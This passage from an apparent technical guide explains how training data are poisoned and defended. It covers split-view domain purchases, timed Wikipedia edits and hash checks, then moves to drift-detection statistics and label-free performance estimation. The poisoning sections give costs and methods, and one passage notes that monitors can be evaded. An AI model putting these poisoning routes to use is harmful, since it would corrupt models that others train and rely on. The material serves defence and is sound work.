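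Just before training, the operator verifies the hashes and signatures again. The NSA guidance advises aborting the run if the database fails its certificate check, and then auditing the database for changes. Checking at this point detects tampering in storage, but not changes a compromised training program makes to the data afterward.

The main limit of this procedure is that a valid hash proves only that the data have not changed since someone hashed them, not that they were true or harmless at that time. If someone tampers with a vibration sensor in April, the false readings it records in May will pass every later hash check.

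### When the content behind a web address changes

Large image datasets often contain web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves, which users must download. Publishers distribute them this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. An image can change between the time it is listed and the time it is downloaded. If its domain name has expired, whoever buys the name controls what later users receive. The NSA guidance calls this split-view poisoning and puts the cost of an effective attack at roughly $1,000, or as little as $60 in some cases.

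In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that less than $60 a year, at July 2023 prices, would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied. In LAION-400M, which has 408 million images, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. To compare datasets, they chose a budget of $1,000, which would have bought control of about 0.1% of the images in COYO-700M on the day of its release. Control of a small share can be enough to manipulate a model. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, trained a model on it, and succeeded in 60% of their attempts to make it misclassify a chosen image.

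The researchers did not poison any public dataset. The domains they bought returned only error messages, and they found no evidence of earlier attacks in the two datasets they searched. Prices and available domains will have changed since then, so the dollar figures apply only to the time of the study.

To defend against this, the publisher can list a hash of each image, and the download program can discard any image that doesn't match. Two of the ten datasets in the original study already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts for them never checked the hashes. After the researchers contacted them, publishers added SHA-256 hashes to six more datasets. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they saw. *DataComp* (2023), a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, includes a SHA-256 hash for each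 image and labels it a "safeguard for data poisoning". But three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes when the researchers updated it.

Rejecting every image whose hash has changed can discard harmless images, because a website may only have resized or re-encoded them. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images with what the same web addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a harmful image that passes. Publishers of smaller datasets can avoid the problem by distributing the files themselves under an identifier computed from their contents. *ScatSpotter* (2024),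 a dataset of dog-waste photographs, is distributed this way, so any change to the files produces a new identifier.

The LAION datasets also show the central limit in practice. LAION (2024), the non-profit that publishes them, says it computed image hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 because of the Carlini study. That December, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset, compared its hashes with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. A hash check would have accepted any of those images that were still online and unchanged. The hashes did make the clean-up easier, because LAION could find matches without opening the images.

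A hash can only reveal changes made after it was computed. LAION-5B draws on web crawls up to September 2022, about six months before LAION computed the hashes. Unless LAION had kept the original files, an image that someone replaced in between could have a valid hash. In LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues counted 175 million modified images about five months after release, though none of those they sampled looked malicious.

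Users also have to trust the list. An intruder in the publisher's systems could change an address and its hash together, or give different users different lists. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of what publishers release, so that outsiders can notice such differences.

### Edits timed before a snapshot

Wikipedia periodically publishes snapshots of its full text. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures the page before the revert, the bad edit stays in that copy permanently. According to the NSA guidance, an industry analysis "demonstrated" that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

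The 6.5% figure also comes from Carlini and colleagues, who modeled it without making any edits. They used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history to estimate how often a well-timed malicious edit to English Wikipedia would survive until the snapshot. To poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, an attacker would have to edit practically every article once, in about a day, without being banned or rate-limited. The researchers doubted that anyone could reach that share. They also noted that repeated attempts on a few chosen pages could succeed more often, and that an effective attack needs to poison far less than 6.5%.

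They proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a given page will be copied. If reviewers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, this protects about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay releasing each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. The researchers estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverted vandalism from 50% to 90%. Neither defence works well against edits that look legitimate to a reviewer.

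Wikimedia has since dropped its mid-month snapshot, though apparently for other reasons. It made the change in January 2026, when it introduced a new export system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page in its public task tracker. The page mentions neither random ordering nor a delay for review. An attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two, but the snapshot date is still public. For the database files that accompany the text, the date is the 1st of the month, according to a reply to a bug report by The Anome, in *SQL metadata files problem*. Wikimedia Enterprise, a service for large users of the data, also offers "credibility signals" that help customers vet pages as they receive them.

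Wikimedia also publishes hashes of its snapshot files. In 2025 users found a faulty copy of English Wikipedia. One clue, described in a report on Wikimedia Phabricator, was that the list of hashes was 23 kilobytes long instead of the usual 135. Such lists help users notice a broken file, but not a malicious sentence that was already on the page when Wikimedia copied it.

Ordinary web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted original to hash and no moderators. The NSA guidance suggests accepting a crawled item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different sites. It advises organisations that cannot vet crawled data against using it for now.

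### How well developers document their data

Even a careful publisher can leave gaps in its records, as LAION did with its cleaned dataset. In mid-2026, the page for one part of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had no dataset card, which is the standard description of a dataset's contents and origin. The page still listed 4,269 downloads in a month. LAION had explained the cleaning in a long blog post, but a user who went straight to the download page would have missed it.

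The same page lists models as trained on the cleaned data. One of them, idefics-80b-instruct, was last updated in October 2023, ten months before LAION released the cleaned version. Its developers presumably used the original dataset, which LAION later withdrew. One page is not enough to tell how common such errors are, but anyone who relied on it to check this model's origins would get the wrong answer.

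A bill of materials for AI is meant to make such checks easier. It is a machine-readable list of what went into a system, including models, datasets, versions and suppliers. Software companies already use similar lists to find products that contain a vulnerable component. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. When a publisher withdraws a dataset, a company with accurate lists can quickly find which of its models were trained on it.

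Accurate lists are hard to get from suppliers. The NSA guidance advises buyers to strongly consider requiring certification that datasets and models are free from known compromised data. Such certification covers only problems the supplier knows about, and a bill of materials can likewise include its author's mistakes. If someone compiled one for idefics-80b-instruct from the Hugging Face page, it would wrongly name the cleaned dataset. Hashes of the files the developers actually used would expose the mistake.

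## How is a change in incoming data detected?

A team can detect data drift by comparing live inputs with a baseline and raising an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain, or by more than the team will tolerate. These comparisons don't require the correct answers for the live inputs, so they can start as soon as the inputs arrive. Batch tests compare two sets of data, such as this month's inputs and last year's. Stream tests update a running total or a window with each new input.

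### Testing one column at a time

The population stability index (PSI) is common in credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones. The team divides the baseline into bins and finds the share of live data that falls into each:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of the baseline in bin i, and aᵢ is the share of the live data. No term can be negative, and the index is zero only if all the shares match. Suppose the pump operator chooses four temperature bins that each hold 25% of last year's readings, and this month's readings fall into them like this:

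| Bin | Last year | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Cool | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Warm | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Warmest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |

The total is about 0.23. Many teams raise an alarm at 0.2, which *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) calls the standard industry setting. Others wait for 0.25, so the same readings would cause an alarm at one company and not at another. Both cut-offs are conventions and don't follow from the formula.

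A fixed cut-off also produces more false alarms when there are few readings. Even when the data has not changed, PSI averages roughly (number of bins − 1) / n for n live readings and a large baseline. With ten bins and 50 readings, that is 0.18, just below a cut-off of 0.2. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on a dataset with 14 columns, drawing every day's rows from the baseline so that any alarm was false. With ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 rows a day, on 29 days at 100 rows and on about 12 days at 150 rows. It raised no alarms at 300 rows or more.

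The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins and takes the sample size into account. If F(z) is the share of readings at or below a value z, the test finds the largest gap between the two datasets:

D = max over z of |F_baseline(z) − F_live(z)|

In the example, the two cooler bins hold 50% of last year's readings but only 30% of this month's, so D is at least 0.20. With a large baseline and n independent live readings, a gap above about 1.36/√n occurs by chance only 5% of the time. A gap of 0.20 is good evidence of a change with 100 readings, where this limit is 0.136, but could be due to chance with 40 readings, where the limit is 0.215.

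### Testing all columns together

Suppose that flow and motor current normally rise together, and a fault breaks the link while each sensor's readings keep their usual distribution. PSI and KS find nothing, because they examine each column separately. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect the fault because it compares whole rows. It uses a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two rows are. A common one is

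k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

which equals 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how fast it falls. The statistic combines three averages:

MMD² = (average k within the baseline) + (average k within the live data) − 2 × (average k between them)

If both datasets come from one distribution, live rows resemble baseline rows as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. If the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. To judge whether that is large, the team runs a permutation test, which pools all the rows, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often a split gives 0.12 or more. The main drawback of MMD is its computing time, which grows with the square of the number of rows. A faster version approximates the kernel with a few hundred random features, and its computing time grows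 only in proportion to the number of rows.

A team can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. The team labels baseline rows 0 and live rows 1, trains the classifier on half of each, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy stays near 50%. On 200 test rows, split evenly between old and new, accuracy would then exceed 56% by chance less than 5% of the time. The rows the classifier most confidently labels as new also give the team examples of what has changed. But the method uses half the data for training, which is a drawback when the live batch is small.

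### Following a stream

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they amount to something:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − mean − k)

Here x(t) is the new reading, the mean is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose the operator measures everything in standard deviations, sets k to 0.5 and raises an alarm when S reaches 5. While the pump runs normally, a typical reading lowers S by 0.5, though S cannot fall below zero. If the temperature then rises by one standard deviation, each reading adds 0.5 on average, so S reaches 5 after roughly ten readings. A single reading one standard deviation above the mean would not stand out, because about one normal reading in six is at least that high. To detect falls as well, the operator runs a second sum with the signs reversed.

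CUSUM requires a known mean and spread. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, does without them. It keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways to cut the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, it reports a change and discards older values. For values between 0 and 1, the limit is

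ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ values, n is their total, and δ controls the rate of false alarms. Suppose the operator records a 1 whenever vibration exceeds 3 mm/s and a 0 otherwise, with δ at 0.002. With 500 readings on each side of the cut, the share of 1s must change by 17 percentage points before ADWIN reports it. With 5,000 on each side, a change of 6 points is enough. The window grows while the data are stable, so ADWIN detects large changes quickly and takes longer to detect small ones.

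### Fast alarms or few false alarms

In CUSUM, the alarm level sets the balance between detection delay and false alarms. Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula in statistics, gives these averages for k = 0.5 and independent, normally distributed readings:

| Alarm level | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to catch a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
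| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 12 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

Raising the level by one adds about two readings of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, which is usually a good trade-off. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. At level 5, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 38 readings, because the allowance cancels the shift and S rises only by chance.

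With hourly readings, one sum would produce a false alarm about every 39 days (940 readings). Monitoring 50 pumps with 25 inputs each takes 1,250 sums, which together would produce about 32 false alarms a day. At level 8, they would produce about three every two days.

Real data rarely meet the formula's assumptions, so the operator has to check the false alarm rate on normal data. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) applied CUSUM to the estimated error of models that infer the state of a radio channel. After calibration on 100 windows of simulated data, the detector met its false alarm target in 113 of 135 cases. This rose to 128 cases when the researchers allowed for extreme values in the calibration, and to all 135 with 200 windows.

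False alarms may worsen a model's predictions if each alarm triggers a reset. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested ADWIN and two other detectors on simulated streams with one abrupt change each, resetting the model after every alarm. More false alarms were associated with higher prediction error in 26 of the 36 combinations of stream, model and detector, and with lower error in two. Later detection was associated with higher error in 23. When the change was mild, models that kept learning from new data without a detector could do as well as those that were reset. A team that retrains automatically should therefore probably prefer a stricter alarm level unless it expects severe changes.

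### What breaks naive use

The most familiar problem is that testing many columns causes false alarms. With 25 inputs tested at 5% each, as in the earlier example, most normal days bring at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.2% per column. For 100 live readings, this raises the KS limit from 0.136 to 0.186. The gap of 0.20 in the temperature example still triggers an alarm, but a gap of 0.15 no longer does. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical counts with and without it. The paper also gives 0.05 divided by 14 as 0.007 instead of 0.0036. Its results are therefore poor evidence of how much the correction helps.

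Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even changes too small to matter become statistically significant. Suppose pump temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 °C and the average rises by only 0.05 °C. The KS gap is about 0.004. With a million readings on each side, the limit is 0.0019, so the change counts as significant. Fifty pumps that log once a minute produce a million readings in two weeks. Consecutive readings also resemble each other, so they contain less information than the test assumes, which makes chance differences look significant too. A better rule is to decide how large a change would matter and raise an alarm only above that size.

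Differences in a few columns can cause false alarms throughout a large table. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They split the live data into 50 sections and ran KS on each column with a Bonferroni correction. It raised an alarm in every section, whether or not they had inserted a change. They traced this to two columns of identifiers, such as content owners' numbers, which showed a gap of about 0.20 between the baseline sample and every live sample. The change they had inserted produced a gap of only 0.06. They suggest removing such columns or sampling the baseline and live data in the same way, but tested neither remedy.

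Seasonality can also look like drift. One of the Trendyol sections crossed into daytime traffic, and its MMD statistic was about 20 times the usual level before any change was inserted. For the pumps, the operator should compare July with earlier Julys and noon with noon. That leaves less baseline data for each comparison, and a new plant may have no data from an earlier July.

A badly chosen baseline can hide a real change. Suppose a pump's temperature rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each week. If the operator compares each week with the previous one, using 1,000 readings from each, the KS gap is about 0.04. The limit for samples of that size is 0.061, so most weeks trigger no alarm. Against a fixed baseline, ten weeks of warming produce a gap of 0.38, well above the limit. But after a legitimate change, such as a new type of pump, a fixed baseline triggers alarms until someone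 replaces the baseline.

Thresholds also need to be chosen carefully. The monitoring tool Evidently AI, described in *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024), has preset thresholds, but users can change them, along with the share of columns that must drift before an alarm. A team can set its own threshold by running the test on past data from a normal period and choosing a level the statistic rarely exceeded. Pullu and colleagues did this for the fast version of MMD, using the 99th percentile of 29 sections without inserted changes. Its false alarm rate was 3.2%, compared with 10% for another test, the sliced Wasserstein distance, which they left at a preset threshold. The 3.2% makes the test look somewhat better than it is because the count includes the 29 sections used to set the threshold, and a single outlier, the daytime section, largely determined that threshold.

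### Testing images and text

A KS test on individual pixels or letters captures little of what a picture shows or a sentence means. Teams therefore often use a model to turn each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for similar items, and then apply MMD, KS or a classifier to those numbers. The choice of model matters. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that the same two sets of files can pass the test with one representation and fail with another.

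The best-known early comparison is by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. They used two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images by adding noise, rotating and zooming, removing examples of one class, or making small changes designed to fool a classifier. They then tried each detector on samples of 10 to 10,000 images, at a significance level of 5% and with five random splits of the data. The table gives the share of changes that some of the detectors found:

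| Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on an image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on a compressed version of each image | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The winning method is convenient because it uses an image classifier's output probabilities, which a team running one already has. The averages combine very different results, though. With 10,000 images, the method detected heavy noise every time but slight noise only 10% of the time. With 1,000 images, it detected 54% of changes that affected only a tenth of the images.

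Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this work in 2026 and came within three to five percentage points of the original figures on average. When they rotated or zoomed images and also removed a class, all three tests they reproduced found every change in the digits but only about 60% in the photographs. For photographs altered to fool a classifier, KS found none of the changes and MMD found 7%. They did not reproduce the best-performing method, which had detected 83% of such alterations with 1,000 images across both collections. An attacker who knew which representation the monitor used could probably evade detection more often, and Rabanser and colleagues say that their approach does not defend against worst-case attacks.

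### Comparisons from 2026

Singh also measured how well the detectors found real changes. The simulation gradually raised the ages in the dataset by 5 to 20 years over ten days, with 200 rows a day:

| Test | False alarm days out of 30 | Share of drift days detected, 5-year shift | Share of drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| PSI | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Classifier | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
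| MMD | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test took about seven days on average to detect the smallest shift and two days to detect the largest. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the most sophisticated of the four tests, detected none of the shifts. Singh blames the default kernel settings. A likely reason is that the columns were not rescaled, since the paper doesn't mention rescaling. One column, a census weight, runs into the hundreds of thousands. Without rescaling, distances between rows would depend almost entirely on that column, and a 20-year difference in age would barely affect them.

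On the Trendyol data, the fast version of MMD did best. It detected 80% of the sections with a strong change, in runs where 5% to 10% of the labels flipped, but none of the weak changes, which flipped fewer than 0.6%. Pullu and colleagues changed only an artificial label, which the tests compared along with the inputs, so these figures do not measure pure input drift. They also ran each scenario only once. Still, the contrast with Singh's result suggests that how the data is prepared and where the threshold is set can matter more than the choice of test.

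*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors for data streams on seven real datasets with inserted changes, using 50 trials for each. Most of the detectors, including CUSUM and ADWIN, followed the model's error rate, which requires labels to arrive promptly. Two less familiar methods, SEED and STEPD, were the most consistent. For abrupt changes, ADWIN's average rank was between 4 and 8, depending on the type of change, and CUSUM's was between 6 and 12. Gradual changes were harder for most detectors. The researchers first shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, which also removed seasonality, so false alarms could be more frequent in a real plant.

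One detector in the benchmark, ABCD(X), monitored only the inputs. It ranked first on every dataset when the researchers abruptly rearranged the input columns. When they changed the labels but not the inputs, its average rank was 13.1 out of 14.

### Inputs to language models

Requests to a language model are harder to monitor than sensor readings, because each request can be ordinary while the mix changes. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) deals with attackers who send many plausible queries to copy a model. It compares a window of query embeddings with a baseline of benign queries, because individual queries may not look suspicious. *ASK-NN* (2026) proposes a nearest-neighbour test for drift in text and tries it on human-written and machine-written passages, whose distributions are very close.

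Privacy rules may prevent developers from reading the requests. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft handles this for an assistant in its office software. Each request gets 21 descriptors, such as intent, formality and length, most of them assigned by a language model. Only these descriptors leave the protected environment. For each descriptor, the system measures the distance between live traffic and a test set and converts it to a score from 0 (no closer than a random shuffle) to 1 (identical). The overall score is a weighted average of these scores.

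An old, handmade test set for creating Excel files scored only 0.284 against a week of traffic from April 2026. Synthetic requests generated to match live traffic scored about 0.92, as expected, since they came from the same statistics. Another language model graded the assistant's accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5, giving it 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the new one, so the old tests had probably overstated how well the assistant served its users. The comparison with live traffic depends on the descriptors, so a change that none of them captures would not affect the score.

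### Changed inputs and worse answers

Even a correct drift alarm does not mean the model has got worse. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between MNIST's training and test images, which were supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The researchers judged the difference harmless. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. The detectors correctly reported a change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

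Levit and colleagues looked for a link between inputs and answer quality in 5,293 requests that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Only seven of the 21 descriptors, including sentiment, intent and query length, consistently helped predict the rating, and only slightly. A large change in most of the others would give almost no indication of whether users were getting worse answers.

Input drift can still be a useful warning. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud detectors over four successive periods in which the inputs shifted, and every model got steadily worse. The study found no significant change in the relation between inputs and fraud, although that does not prove there was none. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a harmful change that input monitors missed. The simulation changed how two variables were related but barely changed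 the distribution of either. A classifier's precision fell substantially, but neither KS nor a distance-based monitor reliably detected the change.

After an input alarm, the pump operator needs evidence about the model's predictions before retraining it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the rows that a classifier most confidently identifies as new with the correct answers, then checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this needed a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as the full sample, but someone still had to supply them.

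## How can a team tell that performance has fallen when correct answers arrive late or never?

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, point out that a team cannot measure a model's performance directly without the correct answers. The best substitute is to have people label a random sample. A team can also wait for the outcomes, rerun a fixed test set, or estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence, though each of these gives weaker evidence of current performance than the one before.

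### Checking a random sample by hand

Suppose a model had an accuracy of 92% when it went into use, and the team wants to know if it drops to 88%. The number of recent answers that reviewers must check is about

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

where p₀ is 0.92 and p₁ is 0.88. The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The bracket comes to (0.446 + 0.273) / 0.04, or about 18, and n is 324. At 92% accuracy the reviewers should find about 26 mistakes in those 324 answers, and at 88% about 39. The team raises an alarm at 34 or more.

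A team needs far fewer checked answers to detect a large fall than a small one. It needs about 90 to detect a fall to 84%, about 1,220 for a fall to 90%, and about 4,700 for a fall to 91%.

The calculation assumes that the team knows the original 92% precisely. If that figure also came from a sample, the team needs about 695 cases in each of the two samples. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are right. If the answers are yes or no and reviewers get 3% of them wrong at random, a model that is 92% accurate will appear to be 89.5% accurate, which is right at the alarm line. The same reviewers should therefore label the baseline cases too. A team that repeats the test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it may want to set the false-alarm rate for each test below 5%.

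*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for tests like this one, whose error rates the team sets in advance. The main obstacle is the time and money that labeling takes. A radiologist would need 27 hours to label 324 scans at five minutes each. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) call fresh labels prohibitively expensive, especially when the data keep changing and labels soon go out of date.

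Random sampling is less useful when the events of interest are rare. If 2% of pumps fail each week, a model that never predicts a failure is 98% accurate. A random sample of 324 weekly predictions would include only six or seven failures, too few to show what share the model catches. The operator can instead check every pump the model flagged and a random one in nine of the rest, counting each missed failure in the second group nine times. This finds more failures for the same work, but the estimate changes by nine failures depending on whether a single missed failure is sampled.

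### Waiting for the outcomes

Outcomes cost less than expert labels because no expert has to review each case. They are also more trustworthy than a reviewer's opinion, since a pump either failed or didn't. But they measure the model as it was when it made the predictions, and rare outcomes accumulate slowly. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of failures caught takes 136 failures. A fleet of 50 pumps with one failure a week needs more than two and a half years to produce that many, while a fleet of 1,000 at the same failure rate per pump needs about seven weeks.

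Early outcomes can also mislead. A lender that reviews January's loans in June knows only about the early defaults, so nearly every prediction that a customer would repay still looks correct. The lender should compare loans of the same age, such as this January's and last January's loans, each after five months. This comparison works only if the customers who default do so about as quickly as before.

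Some outcomes never arrive. The lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its records show only one kind of mistake, approving people who default. It could approve a small random share of the rejected applicants to find out. The pump operator could similarly ignore a few warnings on purpose, but would probably prefer to inspect the pumps and record what the technicians find.

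### Rerunning a fixed test set

A fixed test set is a collection of inputs with known correct answers. It gives a result within minutes, and because the inputs stay the same, any change in the score must come from the system or from chance. For the pump model, the test would show if someone had installed the wrong version or broken the code that computes the hourly averages, but it would not show the effect of the cheaper bearing, because the test data come only from pumps with the old bearings.

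Comparing the two runs question by question makes the test more sensitive. Suppose a new version of a system scores two percentage points lower on 1,000 questions, at around 90% accuracy. If the team treats the runs as two separate samples, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But suppose the team also sees that the new version failed 40 questions the old one got right, and got right 20 the old one failed. Only these 60 questions matter for the comparison, and they should split about evenly if performance hasn't changed. The difference of 20 is 20/√60, or about 2.6 standard errors, which is good evidence of a decline.

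Language models complicate this because the same input can produce different answers, as Rao and colleagues note. A team has to run the test several times on an unchanged system to learn how much the score varies by itself.

A test set can also become too easy or irrelevant. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Google, describe two problems with fixed medical questions. The model may have already seen the questions in its training data. Patients and clinicians also ask different questions from those in exams, and change how they ask as they get used to a product. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues consider such benchmarks a necessary starting point, but one that cannot establish how a system performs in real use. A team can keep the old questions for comparison, add newly labelled cases from live traffic,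 and score each part separately.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Most classifiers produce a probability along with each answer. If the probabilities are calibrated, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, so a team can estimate accuracy on a batch of live cases by averaging the confidence, without any labels for those cases.

Neural networks are often overconfident, so teams usually correct the probabilities first. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a common correction, temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the network's confidence is 88% without scaling and 73% with T = 2. The team chooses T so that average confidence matches actual accuracy on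 labelled validation data.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, replaces the average with a count:

1. Run the model on labelled validation data. Suppose it gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong.
2. Rank those cases by confidence and find the threshold that 80 of them fall below, say 0.71.
3. Count the live cases below 0.71. If there are 120 in 1,000, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

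ATC assumes only that the number of cases below the threshold will still equal the number of errors when the data change. The 80 cases below the threshold don't have to be the 80 that the model got wrong. Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and language datasets, with changes such as blurred pictures and unfamiliar subtypes of an object, and found its estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

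ATC estimates only accuracy, which says little about rare failures. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) estimates each kind of correct and incorrect answer separately, with formulas set out in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022). Suppose ten badly worn pumps have calibrated failure probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the model flags any pump at 0.5 or above:

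| Estimated number | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | Sum of the probabilities of flagged pumps | 3.0 |
| False alarms | Flagged pumps minus correct warnings | 1.0 |
| Missed failures | Sum of the probabilities of the other pumps | 0.8 |
| Healthy pumps left alone | Other pumps minus missed failures | 5.2 |

Before any of the ten pumps has failed, the operator can estimate the model's accuracy as (3.0 + 5.2) / 10, or 82%. The model catches an estimated 3.0 of 3.8 failures, or 79%, and its estimated F1 score is 0.77.

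Importance weighting, a related method described by Leest and colleagues, starts from the labelled baseline and gives more weight to the cases that resemble current inputs. For example, the pump model might be right 80% of the time on hot days and 93.3% on other days. If 10% of the baseline days were hot, its overall baseline accuracy is 92%. If 40% of days are now hot, the estimate becomes 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 93.3%, or 88%. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer estimator for this kind of change.

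It is hard to say which estimator a team should choose. Kivimäki and colleagues found that plain average confidence beat more complex estimators in many of their experiments, though the best method depended heavily on the case. They used synthetic data with covariate shift and models with two possible answers, so their result doesn't contradict that of Garg and colleagues, who tested deep networks on real images and text. A team with labelled data from past months can try several estimators on it and see which comes closest to the true performance.

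### Evidence from medical images

These methods suit medical imaging because a hospital with a new scanner may have no expert labels for its images. But medical images are also difficult because diseased tissue may fill only a tiny part of a brain scan, so a model that marks everything as healthy is nearly 100% accurate. Li and colleagues explain that models trained on such unequal classes tend to be too confident about the common class and not confident enough about the rare one. Temperature scaling with a single T can then estimate overall accuracy correctly while giving a badly wrong estimate of the share of lesions found.

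MOVAL fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence. Its tests covered six tasks in 6,572 settings, with both natural and medical images. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation (outlining objects or tissue in an image).

These are relative improvements, so a hospital would still need to know how large the remaining error is for its own task. Li and colleagues also concentrated on changes in how the images were acquired, such as different scanner settings, which alter the picture but not the disease. A new disease that looks like an old one would be a much harder test.

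### Why confidence can miss concept drift

Suppose the model gives each of 100 pumps vibrating at 3 mm/s a 5% risk of failure. It flags none of them, so CBPE estimates five missed failures and an accuracy of 95%. After the contractor switches to the cheaper bearing, the true risk at that vibration is 30%. The real accuracy is now 70%, but CBPE still estimates 95% because the readings haven't changed. ATC fails in the same way, because the number of cases below its threshold hasn't changed either.

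Garg and colleagues proved that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without an assumption that determines P(y|x), the relation between inputs and answers, in that data. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs. They also showed that an assumption that works for one kind of change can fail for another.

The earlier label shift example illustrates their second point. The share of pumps that vibrated strongly rose from 16.1% to 18.3%. About 2.2% of pumps will fail in a week if the cause is covariate shift, where each reading implies the same risk as before, but 6% will fail if the cause is label shift. A model that flags every strongly vibrating pump will miss about 6 failures per 1,000 pumps in the first case and 18 in the second, even though the readings are identical.

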